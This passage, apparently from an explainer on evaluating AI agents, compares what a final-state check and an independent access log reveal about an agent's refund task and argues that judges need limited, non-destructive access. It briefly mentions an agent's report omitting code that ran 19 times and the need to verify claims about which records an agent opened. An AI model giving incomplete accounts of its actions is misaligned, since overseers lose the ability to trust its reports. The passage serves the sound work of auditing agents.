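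| The final state | Whether the refund is in the payment records now | Whether the agent checked the order first, or whether the refund will last |
| An independent log, which the agent can't change | What changed and when, including changes that someone later reversed | Anything the log doesn't cover, or whether the customer was entitled to the refund |

Looking something up usually leaves the final state unchanged, so a judge needs a log of all access to check a claim such as "I opened no other customer's records." A trajectory lists the agent's commands but may omit some of their effects, which is how code could run 19 times without appearing in a report.

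The judge's own access also needs limits. The AJ-Bench judge could safely click on a slide because it worked on a copy. A company can't replay a customer's refund in the same way, and a judge that tests a live payment system by making a payment changes the records it is supposed to check. The judge that found the outside address in the mailing group could read the final state but not change it.
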